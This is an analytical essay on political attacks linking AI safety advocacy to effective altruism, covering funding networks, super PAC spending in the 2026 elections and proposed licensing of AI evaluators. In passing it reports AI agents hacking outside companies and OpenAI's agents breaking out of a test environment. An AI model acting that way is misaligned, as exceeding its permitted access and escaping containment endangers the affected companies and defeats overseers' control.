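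The accusation did not persuade Congress. Ted Cruz and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, were trying to stop states from regulating AI, most recently through the annual defence bill. Axios reported that Congress had rejected such attempts twice by early December. Some prominent Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, were also warning about AI's risks to children, jobs and safety.

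In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and other company heads called for slower AI development after AI agents hacked outside companies. Scribner reported that Trump compared such fears to "Russiagate" and to his own impeachments, and told Nvidia's chief executive that "The whole thing is a hoax". These events prompted the Pentagon's slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", which it posted on X the same week. In *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) described how the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

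Senior defence officials also criticised effective altruism. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said effective altruism used "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission", apparently referring to Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

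Altman and Elon Musk had also called for a slowdown, and neither fits the usual picture of an effective altruist. Attacking the movement may have been an easier way to dismiss the warning than arguing with everyone who gave it.

About a week later, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump began circulating in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the adviser accused the effective altruism movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and listed Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had built its network. The adviser also brought up abortion and veganism, without tying them directly to Dario Amodei. The adviser seems to have thought that Trump would object to the movement's views on animals and foreigners at least as much as to its views on AI.

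The administration acted on AI risk despite the slogan. By the end of September Trump had signed a memorandum on an AI accord (Parks 2026, *Trump administration misspells United States in AI memorandum*). By mid-October a new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, had held its first meeting. It commissioned a report on AI's risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity and on the control of models. It also gave Michael the job of setting up incident reporting, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. A month earlier, Michael had told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a dystopian ideology.

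Incident reporting is a much smaller step than the slowdown the company heads wanted, so the attacks may have helped the administration resist larger demands. But the Mythos model had already changed officials' minds once, for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance was still warning against "hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

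### How much of the attackers' case is true?

AI advocacy does have links to effective altruism, and reporters have found more of them since 2023. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, investigated "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which about 1,300 AI company employees asked the government in July 2026 to help slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, had helped organise the letter. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and had also been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from FTX's Future Fund. Wang connected Encode, one of the sponsors of California's AI bills, to the movement through the nonprofit's donors.

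These facts support the claim that people with EA ties helped organise the letter, but not Wang's larger claim that the movement planned a public campaign and used the summer's events to carry it out. Some of the links are also weak. Hedley started working at Longview in 2024, more than a year after FTX collapsed. The employees signed a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment, which was a good reason to sign regardless of who circulated the letter.

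Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic were backing groups that warn about AI. The article also drew attention to fellows of the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI. The concern is similar to the one about Horizon's fellows in the Senate. A funder can affect which reporters get to cover AI without editing their work, and readers may not know that the funder exists.

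Some of the money has also reached the right. Humans First, a conservative group, persuaded more than 60 figures loyal to Trump, including Bannon, to sign a letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that effective altruists had played a role in the group's origins. Some of Trump's allies wondered whether the group was "astroturf", a campaign by wealthy interests disguised as a grassroots one. Bannon had been warning about AI in 2025 and probably needed little persuading. Still, a group that presents itself as a grassroots movement has more to lose than an ordinary think tank when its origins become public.

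Sacks's charge that effective altruist donors manufactured public fear could be true even though awareness of effective altruism is low, because an advertisement can persuade people who don't know who paid for it. A stronger objection is that much of the public anger concerns jobs and data centres, which were never the network's main subject. Bankman-Fried's money is also unlikely to have shaped public opinion in 2025, because his Future Fund had closed three years earlier.

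### The technology industry

The label is most familiar in the technology industry, where people have used it as an insult since at least Altman's firing. A Democratic donor and technology entrepreneur told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and their claims about AI safety were "bullshit". The donor had invested in an AI company, so it is hard to separate dislike of the movement from commercial interest.

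Anthropic has tried to distance itself from effective altruism. In 2025 Daniela Amodei said of the label, "I don't identify with that terminology". The attacks could still worry investors as the company prepares to sell shares to the public. According to one White House official, officials there had also advised against a meeting between Trump and Dario Amodei because Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president. Amodei lost access in that case, but the official was describing him personally and did not mention effective altruism.

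Effective altruism also has critics on the left. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their wealth and power. Someone who accepts that argument might distrust effective altruists and want stricter rules for AI companies.

Many of the industry's employees want rules too, whatever executives and investors think of effective altruism. OpenAI staff signed the July letter and objected to political donations by the company's president, Greg Brockman. According to Hashim and Irwin, the backlash led him to pull a $25 million donation to Leading the Future, the main political group opposed to strict AI regulation.

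### The Alex Bores race

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants a single, light set of national rules to override state laws. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has funding from Anthropic, which gave $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections. Amodei also gave $1 million himself.

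Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, he was nowhere near the front of the field at the time, and the attack boosted his campaign. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Leading the Future later spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in June.

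Bores's defeat is weak evidence that ties to effective altruism put voters off. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the district chose one supporter of AI rules over another. It was also a Democratic primary, and Democrats had reacted better than Republicans to a description of the movement. Voters may have preferred Lasher on other issues, or resented the large sums of AI money from both sides. Blaming the label would require knowing how many voters saw advertisements connecting Bores's backers to effective altruism and whether the advertisements changed their minds, which nobody seems to have published.

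### How much AI groups spent

Published totals for the 2026 elections differ widely because they cover different groups. Sledge counted the two main networks. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) used a tracker that includes newer AI groups, and Stan used another tracker. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) added cryptocurrency super PACs.

| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
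| $21.3m | The two networks, for and against Bores | Sledge |
| $50.7m | The two networks, in all primaries | Sledge |
| $72.3m | All AI-focused super PACs, in records up to 6 November | Gage |
| $79m | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | Stan |
| $250m | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

The largest figure includes about $170 million from cryptocurrency groups. Subtracting that leaves $80 million for AI, almost exactly Stan's total. Incomplete records may explain part of the gap between $72.3 million and $79 million. In South Carolina's Senate race, for example, official records listed $3.2 million of spending by Leading the Future's network when press reports put it at $4.8 million. The figures for Bores also differ slightly, perhaps because Stan's, which add up to about $23 million, include allied groups.

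Groups that favoured stronger rules spent $44.4 million of the $72.3 million, and their opponents spent the other $27.9 million. Some of the $44.4 million came from groups funded by teachers' unions and Democratic donors rather than by donors close to effective altruism. These funders objected more to the companies that control AI than to AI itself.

### What happened in November

Leading the Future backed candidates in three competitive general elections, and all of them lost. The table gives the results for the main groups, based on Gage's account.

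| Group | Position | Result in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules | Lost all three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards for advanced AI | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Opposed to AI-industry money in politics | All 11 of their targets lost, counting Jon Husted of Ohio twice |

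Party explains the results of Public First's candidates better than the effective altruism label does. All four Democrats that Gage lists won, while four of the group's five Republicans lost. If voters had punished candidates for money linked to AI safety, the Democrats should have suffered too. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and nearly all of the 11 targets were Republicans, so Gage warned that the effect of the money was hard to separate from the national swing.

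AI did matter to many voters. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined two subjects, and voters angry about a nearby data centre may not have been thinking about extinction. Many people blame data centres for higher electricity bills, and voters opposed them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Rick Claypool, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated the data centres, as well as AI systems that might take their jobs "and maybe kill us all".

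Leading the Future seems to have noticed the public mood. It spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, which was introduced two days after the Hugging Face break-in became public. In Michigan, Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI three weeks before the election. His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, lost despite about $1 million from another pro-AI group.

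In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews beat a Republican opponent she called "Data Center Darline", a nickname that stuck and had nothing to do with effective altruism. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's old seat two years after opponents of SB 1047 had tied him to effective altruists. Weeks before he won, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing him.

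## Could the damage have been avoided or reduced?

Some of the damage could have been avoided if the network had disclosed figures about its funding and no one had denied ties that a reporter could check. Each time either happened, critics had an easy story. But attacks continued after the main remedies were in place, and research on online disinformation drew similar attacks without any link to effective altruism.

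### A new name for the foundation

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the foundation gives several reasons, none about effective altruism or politics. It had begun to work with other donors, but outsiders still treated it as another name for Good Ventures. People also confused it with better-known organisations, and "Open" no longer suited it because it had stopped publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert. Its leaders had discussed the change in February 2025, months before David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture.

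In QOSHE's *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), a partial copy of a Vox interview, Alexander Berger said of the name change that there was "not a problem that it's trying to solve". The timing of the change is consistent with that. But he told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the effective altruism label had "a lot of baggage" and had taken many reputational hits. A name with fewer associations would have been welcome even if nobody chose it for that reason.

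The new name mainly helps counter the criticism that the foundation is one couple's private instrument, but it does not address the criticism that the foundation is secretive. The new website may even strengthen that second criticism slightly, because each fund now shows its own featured grants instead of sharing a central database. This could make it harder for a reporter to add up the foundation's gifts to AI policy groups.

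Critics soon connected the two names. In April 2026, a Washington Examiner article about Jason Matheny explained the change in a sentence. In August, Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026), a story about the coming AI fortunes, included a photograph of Sam Bankman-Fried.

Some critics also object to what the foundation funds, and a new name does not address that objection. For example, the White House memo accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families", and Coefficient supports work on shrimp welfare. Berger told Smith that "being weird is a cost", but said philanthropy should support causes with a strong ethical argument even if most voters would not.

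### Moving the Anthropic shares

In 2025 Dustin Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to charity. The Washington Examiner reported that he did this to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, and Coacci reported that the nonprofit vehicle holding the stake would reinvest the returns. The transfer answers the suspicion that Moskovitz was funding AI policy to make himself richer. It does so better than his earlier promise to give away any profits, which people had to trust him to keep.

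But the charity still gains when Anthropic does well. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in August 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. If the stake was worth $500 million at the first valuation, it was worth about $1 billion at the second, ignoring dilution from new shares. A law that then halved Anthropic's value would cost the charity about $500 million it could have spent on its causes.

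Dan Hendrycks ended his financial interest in Gray Swan by giving up all his shares. Moskovitz could have ended the conflict of interest by having the charity sell the Anthropic shares and invest the money elsewhere, but the charity would have missed any later growth, which was very large on paper. The Examiner still built its April 2026 story around Moskovitz's original investment and mentioned near the end that he had transferred the shares to the charity.

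### Finding other donors

More donors would reduce the network's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre, Tuna said the 2025 figure was over $200 million. Berger (2026) wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in total that year, so roughly a fifth came from outside donors.

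Not much of the outside money seems to have gone to AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly for global health. Open Philanthropy had given more than $580 million to AI safety by then. Tuna said most of the new partners were not part of the effective altruism community. These donors could make an AI policy group look much less like part of a single campaign, but only if they paid for some of its work.

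In October 2025 Coefficient published a post asking for more funders of AI safety and conceding that it held a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

Good Ventures also narrowed the range of its grants. According to *An update from Good Ventures*, it decided to leave a few sub-causes that accounted for less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking, though it generally planned to keep increasing its giving in its existing areas. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone lost Good Ventures' support, said on a podcast that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarises Habryka's view that this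 stifled Open Philanthropy. Habryka is not a neutral witness, but dropping controversial grantees to protect a donor's reputation clearly harms them by leaving them with fewer sources of funding.

The next large source of money will probably be AI companies' own staff. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI stock market listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer valued at about $37.8 billion in March 2026. Stan concluded that independent scrutiny of AI was "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

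Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", although Smith described it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. If those executives become Coefficient's main new donors, AI safety groups will depend on Anthropic's share price instead of on one couple.

### Should people drop the label?

Anthropic's leaders have distanced themselves from effective altruism. In a 2025 interview, Daniela Amodei said that she was not an expert on effective altruism and did not identify with the terminology, which she called "a bit of an outdated term." Effective altruists online found this hard to believe because she is married to Holden Karnofsky. She later gave a more careful answer, comparing herself to people who share some of an ideology's views but have no political affiliation.

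Reporters easily found other ties. Transformer noted that Ben Mann, another Anthropic co-founder, had published a post in 2019 called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Dario Amodei and Jack Clark had signed the Giving What We Can pledge. In February 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

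Keeping its distance from effective altruism did not protect Anthropic from the Trump administration, which had other complaints about the company. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reported that White House officials disliked its support for California's AI law. Dario Amodei had also compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" in a Facebook post urging friends to vote for Kamala Harris, and Anthropic had stopped working with two law firms that reached settlements with Trump. Sacks called the company "Trump haters" as well as part of a "doomer industrial complex". Amodei denied being a doomer, but this addressed only one of the complaints.

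The remedies may have prevented some criticism, but their effect is hard to measure because nobody has counted the attacks before and after each one, and AI became a much bigger political issue over the same period. Criticism continued after all of them had been tried, with the Pentagon adopting its slogan against effective altruism in September 2026.

Advocates disagree about whether to use the EA label at all. In the EA Forum post *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma*, Mjreard argues that many people who call themselves merely "EA adjacent" are overreacting to the FTX scandal, and that they expect outsiders to blame them for it "only because EA was the center of their universe". Saying "I don't do labels" sounds evasive when a label fits fairly well, because a speaker can always explain how far it applies.

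Some replies gave better reasons for avoiding the label. A commenter called conflictaverse compared using it to telling someone who has only met Mormons that you are a Christian. The statement may be true, but the listener will probably draw the wrong conclusion. Effective altruists disagree about whether anyone should be building highly advanced AI, so a Senate aide can't infer from the label which policy a person supports. Another commenter thought people discount a prediction about a team when it comes from a known fan. By this argument, an AI researcher might drop the label to get a fairer hearing even if FTX had never existed.

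Others have defended openness. Sam Anschell, who works at Coefficient, wrote in February 2026 that organisations should expect more press attention if Anthropic money arrives, and should invest in "high-integrity conduct" beforehand. Peter Singer responded to the Pentagon's slogan that October by defending the movement by name. A supporter of the campaign group PauseAI told Mjreard that they identified less strongly with effective altruism than before but still explained the connection whenever anyone asked.

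The two sides are closer than they appear, because people can reasonably reject the effective altruist label without denying ties such as a grant, a job or a marriage. OpenAI ignored that distinction in 2023 when it told reporters that none of its directors were effective altruists. Berger's answer to Smith was safer because it disclosed the tie, which left critics able to object but not to expose something hidden. He said the label had baggage, agreed with the movement's goal and added that "we do fund a lot of the EA infrastructure".

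Openness offers only limited protection, since Politico found many of the fellows' placements on Horizon's own website. But Horizon and Open Philanthropy could have answered Politico's questions about funding in 2023 without giving up any of their work.

### Why did Britain's institute last?

People from the same circles were at least as influential in Britain in 2023. The government gave its Frontier AI Taskforce £100 million and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had backed Anthropic, to lead it. Paul Christiano joined its advisory board. That autumn, Politico reported on EA influence in Britain as well as Washington. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. Labour kept the institute after defeating the Conservatives in July 2024, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

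Part of the difference was who employed the experts. The British government paid the institute's staff, so nobody had to ask whether a foundation was paying them to write policy. Hogarth also dealt with his conflict of interest when he took the job, by agreeing to sell his holdings in companies building large AI models, whereas Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares two years after Politico wrote about them.

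Civil-service jobs and public money cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the American institute had both and still came under informal White House supervision. Party politics probably mattered more. A Conservative government created Britain's institute, and Labour's manifesto promised to go further, with binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, so neither party had much to gain from attacking the people who worked there. The American institute grew out of an executive order that the next president had campaigned against.

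American advocates could not simply have copied the British arrangement in 2023, because Congress had not budgeted for enough experts of its own, but they could have pressed harder for that funding. Public employment does not solve everything. Berger told Smith in 2026 that the British and American institutes had both struggled to keep staff, and that people trained at groups funded by philanthropy could later go to work for regulators.

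### The researchers who studied disinformation

The Stanford Internet Observatory investigated how false claims spread online, including claims about the 2020 election. Craigslist founder Craig Newmark was one of its first large donors, and the observatory had no known link to effective altruism. Republicans accused it of helping the government and social media companies censor conservatives. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Stanford in 2023, and conservative activists sued.

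By mid-2024 the Observatory's founding director and research manager had left, and much of its work was winding down. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the group. The investigations and lawsuits had cost the university a great deal in legal fees, but they may not have been the only cause of the wind-down, because the group's early grants were also running out.

Ted Cruz's letter to RAND similarly accused outside experts of helping officials control what Americans could say. Both groups had advised people in power on a politically sensitive subject, though they had different donors. This suggests that opponents often start with a group's influence and then look for a tie that makes it seem improper. The AI network's influence was publicly known. In a 2024 blog post quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Berger wrote that policymakers would have been "slower to act" without the foundation's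 AI grantees. People who wanted policymakers to act slowly, or not at all, had a reason to oppose those grantees regardless of who funded them.

Critics now draw the comparison themselves. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) likens AI evaluators to the "censorship industry". It describes a cycle in which AI companies commission tests, safety groups publicise alarming results, donors pay for journalists to cover them, and public fear creates demand for more evaluators. Its main example of someone who moved between the fields is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he suggested ways for Facebook to limit Donald Trump's posts without banning him, including a seven-day delay, and in 2023 he joined a committee that advised OpenAI on letting the public help set rules for AI.

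At least one person, Ovadya, worked on both subjects, but advising on public participation is different from testing a model for dangerous abilities. The article's summary attacks METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on other grounds. It says METR's chief executive has supported open borders, and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half of its money from the federal government. Politico had criticised RAND for taking a billionaire's money, so critics can evidently use either private or public funding against it.

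The comparison is imperfect because researchers who call political claims false will anger the politicians who benefit from those claims, whereas warning about biological weapons doesn't require taking a party's side. Opponents of the AI network may have focused more on its donors because the research gave them less to attack. Open Philanthropy also kept funding RAND after the bad publicity, giving it another grant in 2024. Having a single loyal funder probably made the network harder to close, although it also made the network easier to attack.

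### Who may test AI models?

The argument about ties could soon affect who is legally allowed to evaluate AI. Some proposals in Congress would create federally licensed evaluators called "independent verification organisations". *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) lists licence conditions that people involved in writing the bills mentioned around a Washington event in November 2026. The event's rules kept ethanelasky from naming these people, and the conversations produced no written draft to share. This is one person's account, and the conditions may never appear in a bill.

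| Reported condition | Argument for it | Whom it could exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators must be for-profit companies | They would not rely on donors with strong views about AI | METR and other nonprofits |
| They may not take money from funders linked to AI labs | A funder with a stake in a lab might discourage harsh findings | Groups funded by Coefficient, such as Redwood Research |
| They must wait before hiring former lab employees, even those without shares | Recent employees may go easy on former colleagues | Groups that recruit from the leading labs |

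There is a good case for some rule of this kind. Anthropic's safety policy, updated in February 2026, requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who led the update, has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer who expects such donations has a reason to be lenient, even if no donor mentions it.

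Evaluators' policies on taking money from the AI industry vary. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety has no published policy on gifts from AI companies' staff.

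The reported conditions would be a poor way to fix this. Suppose two evaluators each have a budget of $10 million. One is a nonprofit that gets $500,000 from Coefficient and nothing from AI companies, and the other is a business that earns $8 million from the companies whose models it tests. The conditions would exclude the nonprofit and could license the business, even though the business could lose far more money by upsetting one customer than the nonprofit could by upsetting Coefficient. A fairer rule would limit how much of an evaluator's income can come from any one AI company and its shareholders, whether as fees or gifts. This would still exclude a nonprofit that depends on donations from Anthropic's staff.

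The waiting period is easier to defend, but a long one would leave evaluators with less experienced staff, because few people outside the leading companies know how those companies' systems work. A shorter wait, or a rule that former employees may not assess their old employer, would deal with most of the conflict of interest.

According to ethanelasky, the people describing the conditions presented them as a reason to prefer an evaluator funded by Y Combinator to METR, an argument the post calls "ludicrous". Such an evaluator would have awkward ties of its own, because Y Combinator invests in AI start-ups and its chief executive, Garry Tan, had mocked the effective altruists who supported SB 1047. The post also warns that a company could choose a weaker evaluator and point to its federal licence if something went wrong. That could happen even if the scheme were voluntary.

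The condition on funders also shows how hard it is to undo a tie. Moskovitz no longer owns his Anthropic shares personally, but ethanelasky thought his early investment might still disqualify every group Coefficient funds. An evaluator could refuse future grants, but it would risk having to cut staff and might still have to explain its past grants.

These bills could still change a good deal, because few voters follow them and the parties have not taken firm positions. ethanelasky urged AI safety researchers to explain their concerns to congressional staff and suggested that anyone who wanted to work in Congress apply for a Horizon fellowship.
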